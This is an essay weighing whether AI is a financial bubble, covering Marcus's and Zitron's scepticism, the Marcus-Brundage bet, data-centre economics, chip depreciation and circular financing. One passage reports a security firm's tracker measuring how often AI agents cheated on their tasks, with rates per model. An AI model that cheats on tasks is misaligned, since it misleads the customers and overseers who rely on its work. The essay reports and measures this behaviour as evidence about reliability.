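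In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. Aaronson (2026) reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called it "truly, genuinely amazing" and gave much of the credit to Alpöge's months of guidance, to Lean and to mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics. He compared the proof to the chess computer Deep Blue, whose victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997 led to little outside chess.

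Marcus is right about the value of a checker. A model can be wrong thousands of times and still produce a correct proof if Lean rejects every bad step, but most businesses have no such checker for contracts or medical advice. His comparison to Deep Blue is much weaker, because Deep Blue could only play chess and customers use Claude models for programming and office work. His complaint about the proof's length was also out of date within days. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines.

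None of this makes the mathematics profitable. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) said he knew of no direct practical use for the October results, though he expected people to find uses for some of the ideas once they understood them.

### Progress and reliability

Recent results count against the idea that the models have reached a plateau. At the end of 2025, Marcus wrote that many would agree scaling had reached diminishing returns. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that nearly everyone had expected too little progress. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

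A narrower version of the claim could still be true. Companies have changed their training methods as well as the size of their models, so scaling alone might have contributed less than these scores suggest. But customers buy the finished product, which has kept getting better.

Reliability varies widely between models. The security startup Gray Swan ran AI agents through 25 scenarios for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026) and counted how often they cheated on their tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's AI company, cheated in 50.9%, and another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, in 62.8%.

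Cheating differs from the honest mistakes Marcus usually describes, but a customer can't rely on an agent that does either. The spread suggests that developers can greatly reduce the problem without abandoning language models. Even the best figure is worrying for unsupervised work, though. An agent that cheated in 0.8% of its ordinary tasks would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in a hundred tasks.

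### The bet with Miles Brundage

On December 30, 2024, Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out the terms, under which Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The loser will give money to charity, $2,000 if it is Marcus and $20,000 if it is Brundage. A panel of judges will decide, allowing roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort for each task.

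One might expect an ordinary adult to manage four of the tasks: following a new film, understanding a new novel, writing accurate short biographies and obituaries, and learning a new video game. Two require professional skill: writing legal briefs without invented cases and reliably producing bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines. Three involve producing Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries with little or no human involvement. The last is to convert published proofs into a form a computer can check.

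AI has very probably reached the standard for the last task. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how dozens of agents under one researcher wrote a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, 2026) reports that Axiom's agents took 24 days to do the same for the classification of finite simple groups, a proof of about 15,000 pages. The bet's footnote requires 20 successes on 20 papers from different areas, so the judges may still want a formal test, but formalizing those papers would be far easier than either of these projects.

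Daniel Litt, a mathematician whose objections led to that footnote, has had to revise his views quickly. In January 2026 he judged the models to be at about the level of a contest problem, but The Algorithmic Bridge says this judgement was obsolete by May. He had also bet that AI would not soon write a paper good enough for a leading mathematics journal, and he had conceded by August, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*.

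The Nobel-calibre task is harder to judge. The Riemann proof needed too much human guidance to qualify. OpenAI's October results fit better because most came from a single prompt. The judges would still have to decide whether mathematics counts as science and whether any of the results shifted a paradigm.

Marcus wins if AI fails any three of the ten tasks, so failures on the books, the screenplays and one other task would be enough. An early forecast on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him an 83% chance. He may well still win, but that would be little evidence of a bubble, because a company can make a fortune from AI that writes decent software even if its screenplays are bad.

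### How his forecasts have done

By his own count, Marcus got sixteen of his seventeen high-confidence predictions for 2025 right. Other people had publicly disagreed with some of them. *2025 in AI predictions* lists Musk's forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025, and an offer from the programmer Victor Taelin to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have general AI by the end of that year. Marcus also made a prediction specific enough to be proved wrong, that no system would solve more than four of the tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage in 2025.

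Many of his other predictions were easy to get right. In his summary of the year, Marcus wrote that language models still weren't reliable, that the economics looked dubious and that few AI companies made a profit. All of these were true when the year began, and the first two have no clear threshold for being right. Predictions that little will change in a year should usually be correct, and Marcus judged the results himself.

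His predictions for 2026 have had mixed results:

- **No general AI in 2026 or 2027.** This is right so far by the standard of the bet, although the mathematics makes it a closer question than he expected.
- **More work on world models and hybrids.** This is probably right, but it's too vague to earn him much credit.
- **2025 as the year of the peak bubble.** This looks wrong, since the boom ran on through most of 2026.
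- **A growing backlash, with AI an issue in the midterm elections.** This was a good call. The law firm WilmerHale (2026), in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, describes AI as a newly prominent issue. Marcus added that President Trump might eventually distance himself from AI, but in November, as Mowshowitz notes, Trump intervened to reinstate the head of Nvidia after a market fall.

He also predicted that domestic robots would remain mostly demonstrations and that his 2026 forecasts would be less accurate than the previous year's.

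Marcus has been more candid than Zitron about the timing of the crash. In August, in *Two ways it might all fall apart*, Marcus (2026) still expected a collapse but would not say when. In November, in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) admitted that inflated valuations had lasted much longer than he expected. He thought the end might finally be near, because Nvidia's shares had fallen 29% in six months and those of CoreWeave, which rents out AI computers, had fallen 54%. Anthropic nevertheless went public six days later.

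### Will people pay for unreliable tools?

In March 2025, Marcus put numbers on the fourth step in *GenAI's day of reckoning may have come* (Marcus, 2025). He guessed that language models might end up as a $30 billion or $40 billion industry that cost two or three times as much to run. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue alone was roughly half the size he guessed for the whole industry. Its customers are buying far more than he expected, whatever they think of the errors.

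A simple calculation shows how they might be acting sensibly. Suppose a job takes an employee 60 minutes. A model does it in seconds but gets it wrong one time in five, and the employee then has to do it from scratch. If checking takes 10 minutes, the employee spends an average of 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 22 minutes on the job, a saving of nearly two-thirds. If checking takes 50 minutes, the average is 62 minutes and the tool wastes time. The commercial value of an unreliable model therefore depends heavily on how quickly someone can catch its mistakes. This fits Marcus's point about Lean and helps explain why programmers, who can run tests on their code, were among the first to spend heavily.

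Marcus's second commercial argument, which he made in a *Financial Times* article, is that the companies are all building much the same product, so price wars will keep margins low or even negative (Fortune, 2026). The competition is real, but negative margins are hard to reconcile with the gross margins in OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts.

Early estimates of the wider benefits were low. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), by the economist Daron Acemoglu, estimated that AI would raise productivity by about 0.53% over ten years. Acemoglu took about 20% of tasks as exposed to AI and assumed that companies could profitably automate 23% of those within the decade, or 4.6% of economic activity. Multiplying that share by an average cost saving of 14.4% gives a productivity gain of about 0.66%, which he lowered to 0.53% because the remaining tasks would be harder.

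The method is transparent, but its results depend on savings measured in experiments with early models, and it leaves out new products and most new kinds of work. It is also a poor guide to whether AI companies can make money. In an economy of $30 trillion, 0.66% is about $200 billion a year, which would support a large industry if those companies captured much of it.

NANDA, a project that began at the MIT Media Lab, alarmed investors in August 2025 with a much cruder figure, reporting that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. Gizmodo describes the evidence as 150 interviews with executives, a survey of 350 employees and an analysis of 300 public deployments, while Cassidy mentions just over fifty interviews. According to Cassidy, a project counted as a success only if it moved beyond the pilot stage and produced a measurable financial return or a marked productivity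 gain after six months.

Most companies would struggle to measure that so soon, and a company that hasn't measured a return may still have one. The sample of public announcements may not represent ordinary use either. The Digital Insider's *Gen AI makes no financial difference in 95% of cases* (2025) notes that NANDA describes itself as building an "agentic web", so it also had something to promote. The figure is decent evidence that many early projects were achieving little, but it doesn't support the stronger conclusions that sceptics draw from it.

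Later studies measure what people produce. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests, or proposed code changes, doubled per developer, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. That counts against the idea that unreliable models must leave a company with a lot of bad code. But developers with a target to meet can split their work into smaller pull requests, and a change that is never reversed may still have little value.

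A 2026 study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which MIT Sloan describes in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. Reviewing and testing may have become the bottleneck, which would fit Marcus's emphasis on errors, or writing code may never have been the main thing holding products back.

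This gap matters more to AI companies than the Tower of Hanoi does. Developers who are charged by usage pay for the extra 180%, but their employers earn money only from software that people want. In *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?*, Marcus (2026) concedes that friends of his have got a lot out of the models, mainly for coding. Employers will keep paying for the models if the extra code eventually leads to better or cheaper products. If it doesn't, some of the revenue that has weakened the sceptics' case could be temporary.

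## Whether the data-centre spending can pay back even if AI is useful

Customers can keep paying for AI, but too little or too late for the people who financed the data centres to recover their money. The economics writer Noah Smith has argued this since August 2025. In *Will data centers crash the economy?* (Smith, 2025), he wrote that AI was advancing fast and that whoever supplied its computing would take in huge revenue, but he left open whether they would make a profit. Capital spending at Microsoft and Meta had already passed a third of their total sales.

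### The railway comparison

Smith's main precedent is the American railway boom that ended in 1873. Railway companies had borrowed heavily to lay track, and traffic grew too slowly to repay the loans. Jay Cooke's bank, which was financing the Northern Pacific line, failed that September and set off a panic. Telecom companies made a similar mistake with fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. Smith wrote that the big spenders in both cases "weren't wrong; they were just early" (republished in full by Asia Times, 2025).

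Suppose a company borrows $100 million to build a railway line and must repay it in five years, but the line doesn't have enough traffic to earn $15 million a year until year eight. The company defaults, and its lenders sell the line for $40 million. The public keeps its railway and the new owner eventually earns a good return, but the lenders lose $60 million.

How far such losses spread depends on who lent the money. Smith cites the economists Jordà, Schularick and Taylor, who found that bubbles do the most damage when bank credit grows alongside them. The dot-com crash mostly hurt shareholders and bondholders, whereas the 2008 crash threatened the banks. Smith worried about private credit funds, which lend outside the public markets and had begun to finance data centres. These funds and private equity firms accounted for 1% of US banks' lending to non-bank financial companies in 2013 and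 14% by 2025. Most of the loans were short-term and the banks would be repaid first, so Smith thought the danger did not yet resemble 2008.

Zitron made the comparison with 2008 more forcefully in *The Subprime Data Center Crisis*, and Nathan Tankus criticised it in his newsletter, Notes on the Crises (2026). Tankus has long objected to how often people compare the topic of the day to that crisis. He relayed Zitron's preliminary answer that the argument depended on spending by companies outside the four biggest. That spending is large. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) shows that Nvidia's data-centre sales to smaller AI clouds and other businesses nearly tripled in a year to $47.5 billion a quarter. Sales to hyperscalers, the giant cloud companies, were $60.1 billion.

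The comparison with railways may be too favourable. The investor Paul Kedrosky, quoted by Willison (2025), objected that "we aren't building century-long infrastructure", because data centres need new hardware so often. A railway built ten years too early can still be used, but a ten-year-old AI chip may be worth very little. The buildings and power connections last longer, so a bust would leave something useful.

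Competition could also eliminate the profit, even if the timing is right. Smith (2025), in *The AI bust scenario that no one is talking about*, argued that AI might work and spread very fast without making money. The economist Brad DeLong republished the post and added that rivals would give away good-enough substitutes for free. This had not happened by late 2026, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts showed positive margins, but it still could.

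### Cahn's arithmetic

*AI's $600B Question* (2024), by David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, calculates how much revenue the data-centre spending requires. Cahn starts with Nvidia's yearly sales and doubles them, because chips make up about half the cost of a data centre and the rest goes on energy, buildings and backup generators. He then doubles the result to allow a 50% gross margin for the company selling AI to the final customer.

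Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, of which $107.6 billion, about 93%, came from data centres. At that rate, its data-centre revenue would be $430 billion a year. Doubling that gives $861 billion, and doubling it again gives the target of about $1.7 trillion. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue and the monthly figure OpenAI announced in March, both annualised, add up to about $92 billion, or 5% of the target. Google, Microsoft and others sell AI too, but they would need to sell about $1.6 trillion of it a year to close the gap.

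The $1.7 trillion is the revenue that the chips bought in one year must bring in over their working lives. If they last five years, that is about $344 billion a year. Companies bought far fewer chips in earlier years, so the industry doesn't need $1.7 trillion a year today. It would need that much only if purchases stayed at the current level until all the older chips had been replaced.

Cahn's method also leaves out gains inside existing businesses. Meta, for example, uses AI to choose posts and target advertisements, which raises its advertising revenue. But Meta's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about $27 billion higher than a year before, and even if AI had produced all of that increase, it would close little of the gap. Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026) reports that Apollo's chief economist, Torsten Slok, could find no financial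 payoff outside the technology industry.

The sum also leaves out interest and chips that Nvidia doesn't make, such as Google's own, which makes the target too low. In July 2026 Cahn raised the estimate to $3 trillion, based on $1.5 trillion of infrastructure spending that year. The TechCrunch reporter Tim Fernholz, whose account of the update appears in StrictlyVC's *OpenAI loses top exec Fidji Simo*, thought even this was probably too low because memory was getting more expensive. He also noted that the big cloud companies expected their free cash flow to accelerate sharply in 2028.

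*AI's race to transform the world before the money runs out* (Eisenhammer, 2026) reports that Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, an economist at Columbia Business School, expects US AI investment of up to about $9 trillion between 2025 and 2032. He estimates that the American AI sector would then need $3.55 trillion in yearly revenue by 2032 to earn a 10% return. The investment would take 3.2% of US output a year. Smith estimates that telecom spending reached about 1.2% in 2000.

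These calculations use different methods and should not be averaged, but each implies that the sector needs to earn trillions of dollars a year if building continues as planned. Anthropic's recent growth would supply a substantial part of that if it lasted several more years, but growth that fast rarely does.

### Suppliers who finance their customers

Some of the money comes from the companies selling the equipment. In circular financing, a supplier invests in or lends to a customer that then buys the supplier's products. In September 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which promised to fill new data centres with millions of Nvidia's chips.

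The economist Paul Krugman warned that such deals might make the same money look like new revenue as it circulated. Smith answered him in an October 2025 post that Asia Times republished. Some dot-com companies had inflated their sales by buying advertisements from each other, a practice called round-tripping. Smith thought the Nvidia deal was closer to General Motors lending people the money to buy its cars, because OpenAI needed the chips for its real business and revenue flowed in only one direction.

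That seems right, but such a deal still makes the supplier's accounts look better. Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion in a customer that spends it all on Nvidia chips. At Nvidia's gross margin of about 75%, Nvidia has in effect exchanged chips that cost $2.5 billion to make for a stake it values at $10 billion, and it reports a gross profit of $7.5 billion. If the customer fails, the stake becomes worthless and Nvidia also loses a buyer. Smith acknowledged this double risk, though he thought investing in several AI companies could make Nvidia less dependent on any one of them.

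The $100 billion plan did not go ahead as announced. Instead, in February 2026, Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion in OpenAI as part of a larger funding round. Even if OpenAI spent all of that on Nvidia's chips, it would be only about 7% of Nvidia's annual data-centre sales at the latest rate, though Nvidia has made other such deals. US regulators have since opened an inquiry into Nvidia's accounting. The *Wall Street Journal* could not establish the inquiry's precise focus, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil*, so the inquiry is not yet evidence about circular deals.

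Zitron's preferred example is CoreWeave. In *CoreWeave Is a Time Bomb* (March 2025), he argued that the company had borrowed too much at high interest rates, with its Nvidia chips as security, and depended on too few customers. Microsoft had supplied 62% of its revenue in 2024. Nvidia both supplied and invested in CoreWeave, and later agreed to buy $6.3 billion of its cloud services. If demand weakened, CoreWeave's income and the value of its collateral would fall together.

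This is a sound account of the risk, but the predicted collapse has not happened. CoreWeave was among the first companies to receive Nvidia's newest systems in late 2026, although the slump in its shares shows that investors had grown more worried.

Zitron has since extended the argument to Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which are much stronger companies. In Where's Your Ed At's *The AI Demand Bubble*, he doubts that they have much of an AI business without OpenAI and Anthropic. He describes a $35 billion deal, funded by private credit, in which Google sells chips to Anthropic, houses them in a data centre it built and rents them back to Anthropic. He fairly complains that the cloud companies don't publish enough detail to show how dependent they are. But they have other profitable businesses, so they can survive a bad investment that would bankrupt CoreWeave.

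### How long a chip stays useful

Depreciation spreads an asset's cost over the years it is expected to stay useful. A company that buys $60 billion of chips and expects them to last three years records a cost of $20 billion a year. If it expects them to last six years, it records $10 billion a year, so its yearly profit is $10 billion higher for the first three years, even though it spent the same amount of cash. If the chips are useless after three years, the company must write off the remaining $30 billion.

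In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against American mortgages before 2008, accused the big technology companies of understating depreciation by assuming that their equipment would last too long. He argued that Nvidia's chips go out of date in two or three years, and estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. The companies' own assumptions moved in opposite directions in 2025, when Amazon shortened the assumed life of some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, and Meta lengthened its own to five and a half.

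Newer chips make older ones less valuable, but an older chip stays useful as long as it rents for more than it costs to run. Nvidia's H100, launched in 2022, rented for roughly $2 an hour in early 2026. At that price, a chip in use 80% of the time earns about $14,000 a year. If the chip cost $30,000 and the rest of the data centre cost as much again, as in Cahn's method, the owner needs a little over four years to recover the money, before interest. The investment would therefore pay back if the chip lasts six years, but not if it lasts only three, as Burry argues.

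The rental price in early 2026 counts against Burry, since the H100 was by then older than the age at which he expected chips to be obsolete. Later evidence is mixed. A July 2026 TechCrunch article, as summarised by StrictlyVC, described chip prices falling as supply grew. But Anthropic's expensive short-term rentals in the third quarter suggest that usable computing capacity was still scarce.

Old chips could lose their value quickly once supply catches up with demand. Electricity makes up only a small part of a $2 hourly rental price, so owners would keep renting out old chips at much lower prices, which would cover the power bill but not the original cost. Where power connections are scarce, owners may also replace working chips early, because new ones do more with the same electricity.

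### Too much computing or too little

Anthropic is gambling on the same question. It has contracts to pay $895.4 billion for computing capacity in future years. (Eisenhammer gives $518 billion of planned spending, from the version of the prospectus that Reuters saw in early October.) The $895.4 billion is about 13 times Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue. Spread evenly over ten years, it would come to about $90 billion a year, more than twice what the company was then spending on computing.

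Yet Anthropic's immediate problem was a shortage of computing capacity. About half of its third-quarter computing bill went on those short-term rentals, which is good evidence that demand was real and that the company had earlier ordered too little. It is much weaker evidence about prices several years from now, because every large lab has responded to the shortage by ordering more, and much of that capacity will arrive at around the same time.

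Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that a company could go bankrupt if it bought enough computing to serve a trillion dollars of revenue and took in only $800 billion. The cloud providers share this risk, because a customer in that position may be unable to pay for the computing it has committed to buy.

Zitron thinks many of the data centres will never exist. In Ars Technica's *Ars Live recap*, he pointed to the Stargate project for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, which needed more than a gigawatt of power when the town had 350 megawatts of generating capacity. He called such promises "castles on sand". Piper, who joked that local opponents of data centres might have rescued the AI industry, points out in The Argument that delays and cancellations would spare the companies part of the glut Zitron also predicts.

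Piper is right about the industry as a whole, but a delay can still ruin an individual borrower. A developer with a half-finished data centre pays interest and earns nothing, while a rival with working chips charges more because of the shortage. Delayed projects could also all finish at once and still create a glut. Zitron could be right about both the delays and the glut, but he would need to say which companies will lose and when.

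In *What sort of AI bubble are we in?*, Karpf quotes the podcaster Kevin Roose, who recalled that sceptics had recently expected too little demand for the data centres and now asked whether companies could build enough of them to meet demand.

### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy over decades and reject the idea of a sudden leap to superintelligence. If they are right, demand for AI might be real and still come too slowly to pay back the spending on data centres.

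"AI as Normal Technology" separates progress in AI methods from the slower work of building products and the even slower work of adopting them. Factory owners gained little from first replacing steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, after they rearranged their buildings, machines and workforces around electric power. Hospitals and banks will also have to change their procedures before they get the full benefit of AI, and they have good reasons to be careful where errors are dangerous.

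Narayanan and Kapoor share Marcus's concern about reliability and his view that high test scores are weak evidence of a product's usefulness, but they disagree with anyone who calls AI useless. They write that calling AI normal is not meant to understate its impact. In their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024), they say that most knowledge industries can benefit from chatbots and that they use chatbots in their own research.

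They write more cautiously about a bubble than Zitron does. In an August 2024 essay, they noted that companies planned to spend a trillion dollars on hardware and data centres but had little to show for it so far, which had led to fears of a bubble. They blamed the companies for neglecting products while chasing better models, and listed cost and reliability among the problems to solve. They were pleased that the companies had begun to change their approach.

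Revenue has since grown faster than their account might suggest, but buying AI is easier than reorganising a business around it. Researchers found a huge rise in coding but only a small rise in software releases, and Slok did not find a payoff outside the technology industry. Both findings fit the kind of delay described in that account.

Slow adoption is bad for investors even if AI eventually transforms the economy. The Cambridge economist Diane Coyle told Reuters that past revolutionary technologies usually took 10 to 50 years to affect productivity. A chip that lasts five years would wear out before then. If AI spreads as slowly as the normal-technology view holds, heavy losses on today's data centres are more likely, though Narayanan and Kapoor don't predict a crash.

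Optimists reply that AI will speed up its own development. Jasjeet Sekhon, the chief strategy officer at Google DeepMind, has called this self-improvement a "key part of the investment thesis". Anthropic's economists have modelled US growth in 2030 at 2% without AI, 2.4% if AI has a modest effect, 5.4% if the effect is substantial and 15.4% in an extreme case, but they gave no probabilities for these scenarios. The smaller AI's effect, the more the investors' return depends on how much they spent.

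| | Is AI useful? | Will it keep improving? | Will the investment pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zitron | For small units of work | Said in 2024 and 2025 that it had stopped; has since conceded gains | No, most of the money will be lost |
| Marcus | Yes, mainly for coding, but unreliable | Yes, but reliability needs world models and hybrid systems | Probably not |
| Smith | Yes | Yes | Uncertain; revenue may come too late, or competition may take the profit |
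| Narayanan and Kapoor | Yes, with large effects over decades | Yes, but adoption sets the pace | No firm forecast |
| Optimists | Yes, across most of the economy | Yes, and AI will speed up its own progress | Yes, if growth rises enough |
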